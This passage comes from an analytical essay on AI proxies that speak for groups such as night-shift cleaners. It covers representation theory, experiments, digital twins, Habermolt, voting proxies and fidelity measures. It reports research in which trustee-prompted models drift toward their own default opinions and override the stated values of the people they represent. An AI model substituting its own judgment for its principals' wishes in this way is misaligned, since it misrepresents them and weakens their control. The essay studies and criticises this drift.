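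Trusteeship also assumes that somebody can know a group's interests better than the group does. As The Great Thinkers' *The Concept of Representation* explains, Burke trusted a "natural aristocracy" to govern. He thought Bristol's members could virtually represent Birmingham, which elected nobody, because both cities shared the trading interest. A company makes a similar assumption when it offers its model as a voice for night workers who never chose the model.

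Hanna Pitkin, in her 1967 book, thought that each side had grasped part of what representation means. Her example is a man who goes to a financial conference on behalf of a friend who is bad with figures. The friend would panic and probably decide badly, and the representative's job can't be to do the same. Imitation is therefore the wrong standard even when representing one person. But a representative who constantly overrides people's wishes isn't representing them either. In Pitkin's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a representative serves people's interests and also stays responsive to those people. The representative can act without orders, but the wishes of the represented must be able to affect what the representative does.

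Pitkin never adequately explains how to identify people's objective interests. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that she ends up judging representatives by the reasons they give for going against people's preferences. Deployers can still use this as a rule. If a proxy recommends something other than what the cleaners said they wanted, it should report what they said and explain why its recommendation differs, and someone should put that explanation to the cleaners.

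### An experiment with delegate and trustee prompts

Fulay and colleagues tested how much the choice between delegate and trustee changes a language model's votes. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on policies on each person's behalf. Ten of the policies were contested, including immigration, abortion and the minimum wage. Five concerned matters on which experts largely agree (carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination). Each policy appeared in two opposite wordings.

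In the delegate condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition, it scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes and a no would be for that person, in the short term and in the long term. A formula then combined the scores for each option:

U = α·u_short + (1 − α)·u_long

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the short term. The trustee votes yes if U is higher for yes than for no. (In a second version, the model scored six five-year periods and a discount reduced the weight of the later ones. There a high α favours the long term.)

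To see how much depends on α, suppose the transport department promises to spend the savings from cutting the 3:40 bus on an hourly night service in a few years. The model gives this change a short-term score of 30, because cleaners would wait longer for a bus, and a long-term score of 80. It gives the present timetable 60 in the short term and 50 in the long term.

| | Short term | Long term | U when α = 0.8 | U when α = 0.2 |
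|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 30 | 80 | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40 | 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 80 = 70 |
| No change | 60 | 50 | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 | 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52 |

With α at 0.8 the proxy votes no, and with α at 0.2 it votes yes. The options tie at 0.5. Facts about the buses don't determine the right α. A cleaner who plans to leave the job in six months has good reason to want a high one, and a cleaner with 20 years to go may want a low one. The score of 80 depends on the city keeping its promise. If the cleaners see only an even chance of that, and would rate the long term at 20 without the new service, the 80 drops to 50 and the change can't win at any α.

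Fulay and colleagues also asked each model about every policy without giving it a voter to represent. On contested policies, trustee votes weighted towards the long term matched these default answers more often than delegate votes did. Agreement rose from 57 percent for delegate votes to 72 percent for trustee votes with Claude Sonnet, and from 63 to 83 percent with GPT-4o. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. When the proposal was instead to limit or reduce immigration, rejection rose from about 70 to about 88 percent.

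On the expert-consensus policies, trustee votes generally moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. But the models' defaults already matched the experts on almost every one of these statements, so moving towards the experts also meant moving towards the model's own opinion. The shift is therefore weak evidence in favour of trustees. A trustee prompt helps where the model's opinion happens to be right, but there is no expert consensus on whether cleaners should trade a bus now for a better service later.

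The shift was uneven across groups. On contested policies, the share of votes that matched the model's default rose from 19 to 62 percent for Republican profiles but fell from 92 to 86 percent for Democratic ones. It rose from 54 to 76 percent for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73 to 78 percent for those earning over $100,000. On the consensus policies, agreement with the experts rose from 68 to 87 percent among Republicans and from 79 to 88 percent among low earners.

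Margaret Anne Thompson is an invented voter, a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As her delegate, GPT-4o predicted a vote against a government pension for everyone over 65, because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it scored the pension at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 without it. The pension scores higher over both periods, so it wins whatever α is, and the time horizon did not cause the change. Her vote flipped because the model was now adding up benefits and no longer counted her belief in self-reliance.

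Fulay and colleagues describe the drift on contested policies as bias, but some of it could be a fair estimate of people's material interests. Four of the ten contested policies concern the minimum wage, healthcare, pensions and housing for homeless people, and low earners would plausibly gain from several of them. A trustee that correctly worked out who gains would also shift low earners' votes most. The experiment has no independent measure of the voters' interests, so it can't separate the two explanations.

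The voters' opinions were also invented, so nobody can check the delegate votes either. The delegate has Republicans agreeing with the default 19 percent of the time and Democrats 92 percent. It may be exaggerating the gap between the parties, as synthetic respondents did in the Pew Research Center study, and this exaggeration would make the later shift look larger.

The smaller models also gave contradictory votes as trustees. GPT-4o mini voted to raise tariffs in 97 percent of cases and to keep them low in nearly all cases. A planner using such a model might hear that the cleaners want both to drop the 3:40 and to keep it. Newer models have replaced all four and may well be more consistent, but better reasoning would not settle which α to use or whether Margaret's principles count as part of her interest.

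### Deference and the power to concede

Salkin does not think representatives must always defer to the people they represent. An expert may know things a group doesn't, and relying on that knowledge doesn't necessarily put the expert above the group. A transport lawyer who speaks for the cleaners can reasonably tell them that their favourite argument will fail.

The exception, as before, is a group whose oppressors claimed that it couldn't govern itself. A deployer who used a trustee prompt for such a group would repeat that claim in a milder form, by presuming to know the group's interests better than its members do. Without the group's authorisation and continuing contact with it, the deployer should stick to what members have said.

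Even a representative with good judgement and good intentions has to keep consulting the people they represent. Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, ranks the duties to consult an oppressed or marginalised group and welcome its criticism above the duty to advance its cause in public, unless there is a special justification. So if a proxy wins the cleaners a better timetable without consulting them, its deployer has still done something wrong.

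Consulting a group is not enough to justify making concessions on its behalf. In 1895 Booker T. Washington, whom many white Americans treated as the spokesman for Black Americans, told an audience in Atlanta that "the agitation of questions of social equality is the extremest folly". He also pledged his race's patient help to white southerners. W. E. B. Du Bois complained that the public had been only too willing to reply, "If that is all you and your race ask, take it." Salkin explains that a concession can anchor an audience's expectations, which makes it hard for the group to ask for more later. She distinguishes this from overcommitting, where a representative acts as though they could bind people who never gave them that power.

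Salkin's rule that concessions need the group's authorisation keeps a speaker from giving away what belongs to other people. Authorisation to speak doesn't automatically include permission to bargain, so if the cleaners want their proxy to negotiate, they should explicitly permit that and set limits.

This counts heavily against an unauthorised trustee proxy. In the worked example, a yes vote gives up a bus now in return for a promise, which is a concession even though a formula produced it. Salkin warns that one danger of unchecked representatives is that they may give up short-term gains for possible long-term ones when members would not choose to, and a low α builds that danger into the proxy.

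A proxy can still report what people have said about a compromise. For example, it can tell the council that four of the ten cleaners interviewed could manage with a 4:10 if the stop had lights. This informs the council without making an offer. If the planner asks what the cleaners would accept in exchange for the 3:40, an unauthorised proxy should list what cleaners have asked for and leave the bargaining to them.

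### Matching the target to the use

The spread of views is the best target when a planner uses a proxy privately to prepare a survey. The planner is trying to find out what to ask, and an objection they hadn't considered helps more than the most common answer. The proxy doesn't need to pretend to be a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer argue that international bodies often represent *discourses* (shared sets of assumptions and arguments) more than they represent actual people. A proxy could likewise set out the main arguments for and against the 3:40 without claiming to know how many cleaners hold each one.

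A proxy that forecasts how people will answer a survey should match what they say now, since the real answers will eventually show whether the forecast was accurate. At a public meeting, the proxy should report what members have said and how they disagree, and it should make no concessions on their behalf. It should present what members would say if informed only when real members have seen the information and responded to it.

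A judgement about the cleaners' interests can be valuable too, but the department should present it under its own name, as advice about the cleaners. If the department writes "Our assessment is that longer waits at an unlit stop would be dangerous", the council knows to ask for evidence, whereas the same claim in a simulated cleaner's voice sounds like testimony. One consenting person with a digital twin is in a different position. They may want the kind of help Pitkin's friend needed at the conference, and they can decide which matters to hand over to the twin, choose the α and change it later.

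The represented group should choose the target wherever it can, because the choice decides whether its own opinion counts. Fulay and colleagues say a system that leans towards trusteeship should tell its users so. The user of an AI proxy is the planner, so the department has to tell the cleaners as well. Fulay and colleagues also warn that widespread trusteeship would give model providers a lot of power, since the same defaults would shape decisions in many places.

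If the group can't be reached in time, the deployer should fix the target and any weights before anyone sees the answers, and publish them. Otherwise a planner who dislikes the result at α = 0.8 can try 0.2. Until the group says otherwise, the proxy should keep to members' recorded views, including where they disagree. This fits a moderate position Pitkin describes in the old debate, that a representative may act as they think people would want but must obey once those people give instructions. The cleaners could give instructions at a union meeting, and the department would then have to change the proxy.

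## Building the proxy, and what each method needs from the people represented

After choosing the target, a deployer still has to give the model material to work from. The quickest methods require nothing from the represented group, while the slowest take hours of each member's time and leave them with more work afterwards. The choice of method largely determines whose words the answer is based on and how much say those people have over it.

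### Persona prompts and demographic profiles

The simplest proxy needs only a one-line persona prompt. A planner can have it running in a minute, without the consent or even the knowledge of the people it represents.

Outsiders wrote much of the text that shapes the proxy's answer. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants* that text on the web rarely identifies its author. A cleaner who complains online probably writes "I was stuck there until five" without mentioning the job. The phrase "night-shift cleaner" appears where someone, perhaps a journalist or a cleaning company, is describing cleaners, so a prompt that uses the phrase steers the model towards outsiders' accounts. Wang and colleagues use the term *misportrayal* for the outsider's picture of the group that results. When they asked GPT-4 for a visually impaired person's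 thoughts on immigration, its answer focused on not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border.

Wang and colleagues also expect *flattening*, where the proxy shows a group as more uniform than it is. In training, a model gives each possible next word a probability p and receives a penalty of −ln p for the word that actually follows. They argue that this causes flattening by rewarding the likeliest answer and discouraging variety, but that can't be the whole explanation. Of the 100 cleaners in the earlier example, 62 wanted to keep the 3:40, 25 could manage with a later bus and 13 had no opinion. A model whose probabilities match that split has an average penalty of 0.91. One that puts 90 percent on "keep it" and 5 percent on each of the others has a penalty of 1.20, so the training favours the true mix. Later training, which turns a raw model into a polite assistant, may cause more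 of the flattening, and so may the planner, who asks once and sees one answer.

Two changes reduced these faults in the 2023 models that Wang and colleagues tested, but didn't remove them. One is to use a name in the prompt, such as "Darnell Pierre", instead of "a Black man", because names do appear next to what people write. The other is to raise the model's *temperature* setting, which makes it pick less likely words more often.

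A demographic profile adds facts such as age, gender, race and political party, which a deployer can get from a census or a survey firm. The model's answer still describes a type of person rather than the individual. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a model only such facts, and its answers agreed more often with those of a simulation given no information about the person than with the person's own. The profile may also omit the facts that matter. Whether a cleaner needs the 3:40 depends on when the shift ends and where the cleaner lives, and a standard demographic profile includes neither.

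### Retrieval from what members wrote

A deployer can also collect texts that group members have written and have the model answer from the relevant passages, as Ask Amina did with its collection of documents. A bus proxy could use cleaners' complaints to the bus company and their posts on a local forum.

*PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026) describes a careful version for product designers. The system searches real customer statements at every conversational turn, answers only from what it finds, and cites the source. If it finds nothing relevant, it declines to answer. A planner who reads "no complaint mentions a later bus" learns something true about the evidence.

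Even when the sources are genuine, selecting among them can distort what a community said. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied Reddit Answers, which searches Reddit posts and merges them into one reply. They asked it 10,000 questions, three times each. The system strongly favoured comments that were already prominent, and it favoured formal, directive language over personal experience. Its answers used "I" and related words much less often than the comments it drew on. It routinely combined evidence from several communities, and its answers varied between runs, mainly because it retrieved different posts.

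For the cleaners, a well-written letter from one practised complainer could outweigh ten short messages. "I walk home with my keys in my fist" might become "some users report safety concerns". People who never write to the bus company, perhaps because they aren't confident in the local language, don't appear at all.

This method needs no new work from the cleaners, so it is easy to forget to ask for their consent. They wrote to the bus company to get a bus fixed, or to each other to swap advice. Letting others read a post doesn't mean agreeing that a machine may use it to speak for one's occupation. The department should at least ask the forum's members before copying their posts, and remove details that could let an employer identify someone.

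### Training on survey answers

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. For *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,362 questions from established opinion surveys and 70,000 records of how particular subgroups had answered. They trained the model to give each possible answer a probability close to the share of people who chose it. The gap between the model's predictions and people's answers was up to 46 percent smaller than with other methods.

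The model outputs a spread of answers, such as "62 percent keep, 25 percent later, 13 percent no opinion", which suits a deployer who wants to show how a group disagrees. It is trained on real people's answers, but only to questions that pollsters chose. National surveys rarely include questions about night buses and usually include too few night cleaners to analyse separately, so the model would have to extrapolate from a broader group such as "low-income workers in cities". A city that surveyed enough cleaners to train its own model would already have their answers to the questions it asked.

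People who answer a poll agree to have their answers counted. It is doubtful whether this consent also covers building a model that will answer new questions in their group's name. A survey's introduction could mention this use and let respondents refuse it.

### Digital twins of individual people

The methods so far produce a type of person or a percentage. Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 real American adults, and much later work on digital twins follows theirs. They first published it in 2024 and have since repeated the simulations with a newer model. Their interview-based twins work as follows:

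1. A voice program interviews the participant for about two hours. It follows a script from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study, which begins by asking for the story of the participant's life.
2. After each reply, a language model chooses between a follow-up question and the next item in the script. It asked about 82 follow-ups per interview.
3. The program saves the transcript, in which the average participant speaks some 6,500 words.
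4. To consult the twin, a researcher's program pastes the whole transcript into a prompt with up to four survey questions and asks the model to predict how this person answered them.

Twins built from interviews answered survey questions about attitudes more accurately than twins built from demographic profiles, and they lost little of that advantage when four-fifths of each transcript was discarded. But the transcripts contained the answer to only about one survey question in ten, and enough information to infer it for about four more. (If someone mentions being a full-time student, they probably have no boss.) For the other half, the model presumably relied on what people of that kind tend to say, as it does with a persona prompt.

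Park and colleagues spent more than six months working out the consent procedure with their university's ethics board. Participants received $60 for the interview and first round of surveys. The researchers told them that the data would be used to simulate how they might behave, that full anonymity was hard to achieve, and that future models might infer more about them than current ones can. Participants can withdraw at any time, and the university will try to honour withdrawal requests for 25 years. The terms allow only academic use, so Simile, a company three of the researchers later co-founded to develop AI simulations of people, would have to recruit its own participants and ask for their consent.

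These participants could withdraw, but they had no way to correct the twin. Withdrawing is too drastic for someone who only wants to fix a misstatement of their views.

A questionnaire takes less effort to process than a long interview. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) uses a panel called Twin-2K-500, whose members had each answered more than 500 questions. The model is given a person's earlier answers and a new survey, which it fills in as that person's "digital twin". The typical fault is that the twin matches the population better than it matches the person. A questionnaire also misses whatever its author didn't think to ask about, so a cleaner can't report an unlit bus stop if no question covers it.

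Building a proxy from private messages requires no interview. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one author's messages to build a system that imitates that author in chat. Such an archive captures how someone really talks, but other people wrote half of it. Wellyanto and colleagues note that commercial assistants now connect to message archives, and that the strongest public objection to one such product was made on behalf of the conversation partners, who had never agreed. If a cleaner offered the city their shift's group chat, that cleaner's consent wouldn't cover the colleagues in it.

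### Judging a representative by the outcome

A twin can get a person's phrasing wrong and still serve them well in a meeting. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, therefore define a good representative by what the group ends up deciding. They measure the gap between two cases:

gap = max L(E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)])

Here ω is the outcome when the people take part, and ω′ is the outcome when proxies replace some or all of them. Q scores how well an outcome suits each participant, E averages over chance, and L measures the difference. The maximum is taken over a range of decision procedures and ways of scoring, so a good representative has to keep the difference small even in the worst case.

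Jarrett and colleagues used records of 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write each person's criticism from that person's opinion and the draft. One participant had warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model wrote that the statement captured "the nuances of the issue well", while the larger one repeated the warning. When the trained models wrote the criticisms, participants would have agreed with the final statement about as much as before, by another model's estimate.

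Judging a proxy by outcomes can miss its faults. When an untrained model replaced one person's criticism, that person's estimated agreement with the final statement fell. But an AI judge that compared the final statements with the originals found little difference between trained and untrained substitutes. Jarrett and colleagues think this is probably because the mediator ignores unusual criticisms. If so, a useless proxy for a cleaner whose objection nobody else shares could pass such a comparison, because the procedure would have ignored the real cleaner too. The researchers' definition guards against this by including other procedures, but the experiment used only one.

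The participants gave informed consent and received more than the living wage. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that their models replace only the criticism step and that no human participant checked the results. They want to use such representatives to try out decision procedures, and say they don't advocate them as a substitute for human accountability.

### Habermolt, where people can correct their agents

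Joseph Low and Oscar Duys wanted the absent person to keep some control. With colleagues, they built Habermolt, a public website where each user has an AI agent that joins discussions on their behalf. They call this AI-delegated deliberation in their paper, *Habermolt* (2026). When they wrote it, the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

An agent starts by interviewing its user and saving what it learns in a text file, its memory. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges it knows enough. It then writes a short opinion from this memory, without contacting the user. The user can also send it to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews them on that topic.

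The interview can shape the views it collects. Low and Duys's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the example of a ban on social media for under-15s. The same parent leans towards the ban when asked about children's mental health, but against it when asked whether the state should control what teenagers do online.

Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled each other more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 after interviews, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect the opinions reflected the model's own view. But the comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic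 interviews, and users who choose to give an interview may already hold more distinctive views.

To combine the opinions, agents propose consensus statements and rank all the proposals. The site picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. If one statement beats every other head to head, it wins. (If none does, the method compares chains of victories.) Suppose 100 agents ranked three statements about the night bus:

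| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Keep the 3:40 | The city should value night workers | Move the bus to 4:10 |
| 40 | Move the bus to 4:10 | The city should value night workers | Keep the 3:40 |
| 15 | The city should value night workers | Keep the 3:40 | Move the bus to 4:10 |

"The city should value night workers" beats "keep the 3:40" by 55 to 45 and "move the bus" by 60 to 40. It wins although only 15 agents ranked it first, and the council learns nothing from it about the timetable.

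Something similar seems to happen on Habermolt, even though the instructions tell agents to rank vague statements low. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, using two AI models as judges and no human users. The site's own method produced the statements that best fitted the agents' views, but the judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how usable they would be to a policymaker. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. It is less clear how much being specific reduced the fit with agents' views, because one judge preferred these statements to a plain baseline for 26 percent of agents and the other for 87 percent.

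Users can edit anything their agent has written, and the site then recalculates the result. Once a week, it emails them one action they may want to check. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight ever revised one. Low and colleagues don't assume that the other 83 were content, and the Cooperative AI Foundation adds that people won't check an agent when the outcome doesn't affect them. An AI picks the action for the weekly email by comparing the agent's actions with its memory, so if the memory is wrong, an action that matches it will look fine.

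In the few corrections they made, users often toned down claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting". Some of these overstatements may come from the site's instructions, which forbid "however" and other hedges and ask for a clear position. Other users added considerations that the agent had left out, and one complained that they didn't understand the opinion it had given as theirs. A correction usually updates the agent's memory but not the opinions it has already given in other discussions, so users have more to go back and fix when their agent has done more for them.

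Habermolt's users consent more fully than people whose old survey answers are used to build a model. Still, they agree only once, and their agent may later join discussions they haven't heard of. Each agent also represents only the person who briefed it, so the agents of 40 cleaners have no mandate from other cleaners.

### Proxies that vote

Some proposals would have briefed agents vote. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for small investors. Fund managers usually vote on these investors' behalf at company meetings, and when Vanguard, a fund company, offered investors a choice of voting policies, only 2 percent took part. Under the proposal, investors would describe their background and priorities, partly in their own words. A prompted or fine-tuned model would then estimate the probability that each investor would support a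 given measure. The fund would weight each estimate by the investor's share of the money and add up the results.

Small technical choices can decide such a vote. Say three investors hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of a fund, and the model estimates their chances of supporting a proposal at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The weighted support is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.60, so the fund votes yes. If the fund first rounds each estimate to a yes or no, only the largest investor counts as a yes, so support falls to 40 percent and the fund votes no. Fulay and colleagues allow either approach.

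Investors would be told of each vote and the reasons for it, and could correct their representative. Fulay and colleagues worry that nobody may be clearly accountable when a vote misrepresents an investor, that models may serve some groups worse than others, and that investors may disengage further. They also concede that adding up separate predictions isn't deliberation. Their reply on disengagement is reasonable, since most small investors hardly take part now and have little influence to lose. But the proposal relies on investors correcting their representatives, and experience with Habermolt suggests that few will. Fulay and colleagues also call AI representatives "incorruptible", which fits badly with their warnings about manipulation and capture.

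*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, AI Frontiers, 2025) extends the idea to politics. The proxy would learn a citizen's views from past votes and conversations, advise on ballot questions, and ask the citizen when it was unsure. More speculatively, it could vote on the citizen's behalf, which would allow ballots with hundreds of items or a legislature in which millions of proxies debate. Schneier and Sanders argue that citizens already hand most decisions to distant institutions, and that proxies could give a voice to people whom elections leave out.

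They themselves warn that a proxy might misread its owner, favour the company that built it, or be hacked. They are most concerned that people, who form their political views by arguing with each other, could lose the ability to do so if machines argued for them. For now, they want AI to support civic engagement.

A proxy should ask when it is unsure, but it can do so only if it can tell when it is guessing. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists this ability among the things developers have yet to build. Habermolt's agents were supposed to join only discussions they knew enough about, but dozens of them still opened with the same phrase.

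### Consent from the group

A proxy for cleaners would affect cleaners who contributed nothing to it, even if everyone whose words went into it had agreed. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that nobody should simulate a population for policy without its participation. In their view, members should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model, and showing them the finished results is not enough. If the model's output conflicts with what the community reports, the developers should treat that as the model's failure. Members should also get the results in plain language and have a formal chance to contest them before anyone uses them in a recommendation.

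These demands are heavy if a planner only wants help drafting a survey, but reasonable if the proxy will address the council. Early involvement also has a practical benefit, since a cleaner who helped choose the questions would probably have mentioned the unlit stop.

### One question, three night bus proxies

Suppose the planner asks whether the cleaners could manage if the 3:40 left at 4:10 instead. Three of the methods might give these answers:

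| Method | Possible answer | What the cleaners had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | "It would be hard after a long shift, but I'd manage if the later bus was reliable." | Nothing. They may not know that the proxy exists. |
| Retrieval from complaints | "Eleven complaints ask the city to keep the 3:40, and six of them mention the unlit stop. None discusses a 4:10 bus." | Write to the bus company at some point, and agree to the new use of their letters. |
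| Agents briefed by each person | "Of 40 cleaners who briefed an agent, 23 want to keep the 3:40, 11 could take a 4:10 if the stop had lights, and six gave no clear view." | Give a 20-minute interview, check what the agent wrote, and correct it when it is wrong or their shifts change. |

Of the three methods, only the persona prompt gives the planner a yes, and no cleaner took part in it. The briefed agents give the most useful answer, but the interviews alone take the 40 cleaners more than 13 hours in total. Phoning each cleaner for five minutes would take a quarter of that time, so the agents make sense only if the city has many more questions to ask and the cleaners would rather brief an agent than answer the phone.

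## Testing whether the proxy sounds like the group

A deployer can check any of these proxies by asking it and some real members of the group the same questions, then comparing their answers. The same proxy can look excellent or useless depending on how the deployer measures the match.

### Five measures of fidelity

- *Error in the average* is the gap between the proxy's average answer and the group's. Researchers often divide it by the standard deviation of people's answers (a measure of how widely they spread around the average), so that they can compare questions with different scales.
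- *Error by subgroup* is the same gap for one part of the group. These errors can cancel out. If the proxy overstates support for the 3:40 by 10 points among hospital cleaners and understates it by 10 among an equal number of office cleaners, its overall figure is exactly right.
- *The ratio of standard deviations* compares the spread of the proxy's answers with the spread of people's. A ratio of 1 means the right amount of disagreement, and a ratio below 1 means flattening.
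- *Correlation across individuals* shows whether the people who gave high answers also have proxies that gave high answers. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, and it requires a separate proxy for each person.
- *Accuracy* is 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range). The mean absolute deviation is the average distance between a person's answer and their proxy's, and the range is the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers.

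Suppose 100 cleaners rate how safe they feel at the bus stop, from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe), and 20 of them choose each answer. A proxy that always answers 3 is two points away from 40 cleaners, one point away from another 40 and exactly right for the other 20. Its mean absolute deviation is 1.2 and the range is 4, so its accuracy is 1 − 1.2 ÷ 4, or 70 percent. Two other proxies make different mistakes:

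| Proxy | Error in the average | Ratio of standard deviations | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 0 | 0 | None | 70% |
| Gives each answer 20 times, but to the wrong people at random | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Answers one point too high for everyone (5 stays 5) | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 80% |

The first proxy gets the average right but doesn't show who holds which view. A council that relied on it would conclude that the stop is acceptable and miss the 20 cleaners who feel very unsafe. The second proxy shows those cleaners but scores 10 points lower on accuracy. (Random guessing would give the same result here, but only because the cleaners happen to be evenly split.) The third proxy scores highest on accuracy but makes the stop sound safer than it is.

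So the measure has to fit the target. If the planner wants to know how the cleaners disagree, the spread and the subgroup errors matter most, and it doesn't matter which simulated cleaner holds which view. A digital twin speaks for one person, so its answers need to match that person's own. Albrecht's 20-question test of Ask Amina scored replies against the most common answer, so it couldn't detect either kind of failure.

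### The Columbia mega-study

The broadest test of digital twins so far is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), by a team based mainly at Columbia University. The team ran 19 new studies with 1,784 members of the Twin-2K-500 questionnaire panel and their twins. They preregistered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article.

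To find out how much the personal information helped, the researchers also tried giving the model less of it:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no model: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is a modest improvement on the 0.629 that random answers got. The gain over demographic facts alone was 0.002, which could easily be chance (p = 0.37). Panel members had spent almost two and a half hours on the original questions.

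People don't always answer the same question the same way, so the ceiling for a model's accuracy is below 100 percent. In an earlier test of the same panel, people scored about 82 percent when they answered the same questions again. Twins were 72 percent accurate, or 88 percent of that score. The earlier test used other questions, so its results are only a rough benchmark for the new studies. By that benchmark, a model that knows nothing about the person covers 56 percent of the distance from random answers to a retested human, and giving it the person's earlier answers raises this to 63 percent.

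The personal data helped more with correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5, which is still one point off for each person but puts them in the right order. Even so, a correlation of about 0.2 means the twins' answers account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

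The twins were also too similar to one another. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed from its own person's by 0.252 on average, but by only 0.175 from the answer of a model with no personal information and 0.132 from that of a model given demographic facts. So a twin's answers were mostly what the model would have said anyway, adjusted for the type of person.

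The twins did better on averages, but still not well. Their average answer missed the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten people would give an estimate of similar quality. The transport department could get such an estimate by phoning about ten cleaners.

Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, or moderate religious attendance. Night-shift cleaners are mostly low-paid, so the average accuracy a company quotes to the city is probably too high for them. Correlations were also lower on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable than the others.

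Some of the errors were systematic. Twins were more likely than their human counterparts to think that people are fair and can be trusted. They accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive. They also did much too well on questions with a correct answer. Simulated cleaners might therefore answer as though they had all read the draft timetable. A department that wanted to know what cleaners say now would get something closer to what they might say if informed, without having chosen to ask for that.

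Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, changed the temperature setting, and fine-tuned a model on the panel's data. The best correlation from any setup was 0.232.

### Why another study reports 85 percent

Park and colleagues reported that digital twins built from two-hour interviews were 85 percent accurate on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Companies that sell digital twins have an obvious reason to prefer this figure to a correlation of 0.2, but both results can be correct because they measure different things.

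Park and colleagues calculated the 85 percent by dividing the twins' accuracy by how accurately people reproduced their own answers later. If people give the same answer again 80 percent of the time, a twin that matches them 68 percent of the time scores 85 percent. The adjustment is fair because a twin shouldn't be expected to predict a person's changes of mind, but it also raises the score of a bad proxy. With the rough ceiling of 82 percent, the Columbia twins would score 91 percent by this method, and random answers would score 77 percent.

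Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation, which they calculated across questions for each participant, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across participants for each question. To see why this matters, suppose a survey asks cleaners to rate the importance of 20 things, from safe stops to the colour of the seats. Nearly everyone rates safety high and colour low. A proxy that gives every cleaner the same ratings will correlate well with each of them across the 20 questions, even though it doesn't distinguish between them and its correlation across cleaners on each question is zero.

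The tests may also have differed in difficulty. Park's transcripts contained or implied about half the survey answers, whereas the Columbia team deliberately asked about new subjects. Peng and colleagues object that Park's data are not public, which makes it hard for others to judge how much the interviews overlapped with the test. A direct comparison would need both kinds of twin to answer the same new questions.

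The Columbia result is the better guide for the bus proxy, because the planner wants to ask about a timetable change that no interview or questionnaire has covered and find out which cleaners it would hurt.

### From silicon samples to synthetic polls

Pollsters usually need the views of a population, so they can tolerate errors about individuals if those errors average out. In an early, encouraging study from 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave a language model the backgrounds of real survey participants and found that its answers resembled those in the American National Election Studies, a major academic survey. It is still unclear how much of the resemblance came from inference and how much from memorization, since a model's training text may include the results of well-known surveys.

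A year later, Bisbee and colleagues found that the averages of synthetic answers could look right while much else was wrong. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) reports that the answers did not reproduce the links between people's characteristics and their opinions, and that they changed when the company updated its model. Later papers still tended to cite the Bisbee study as evidence that language models can reproduce public opinion, because of its findings on averages.

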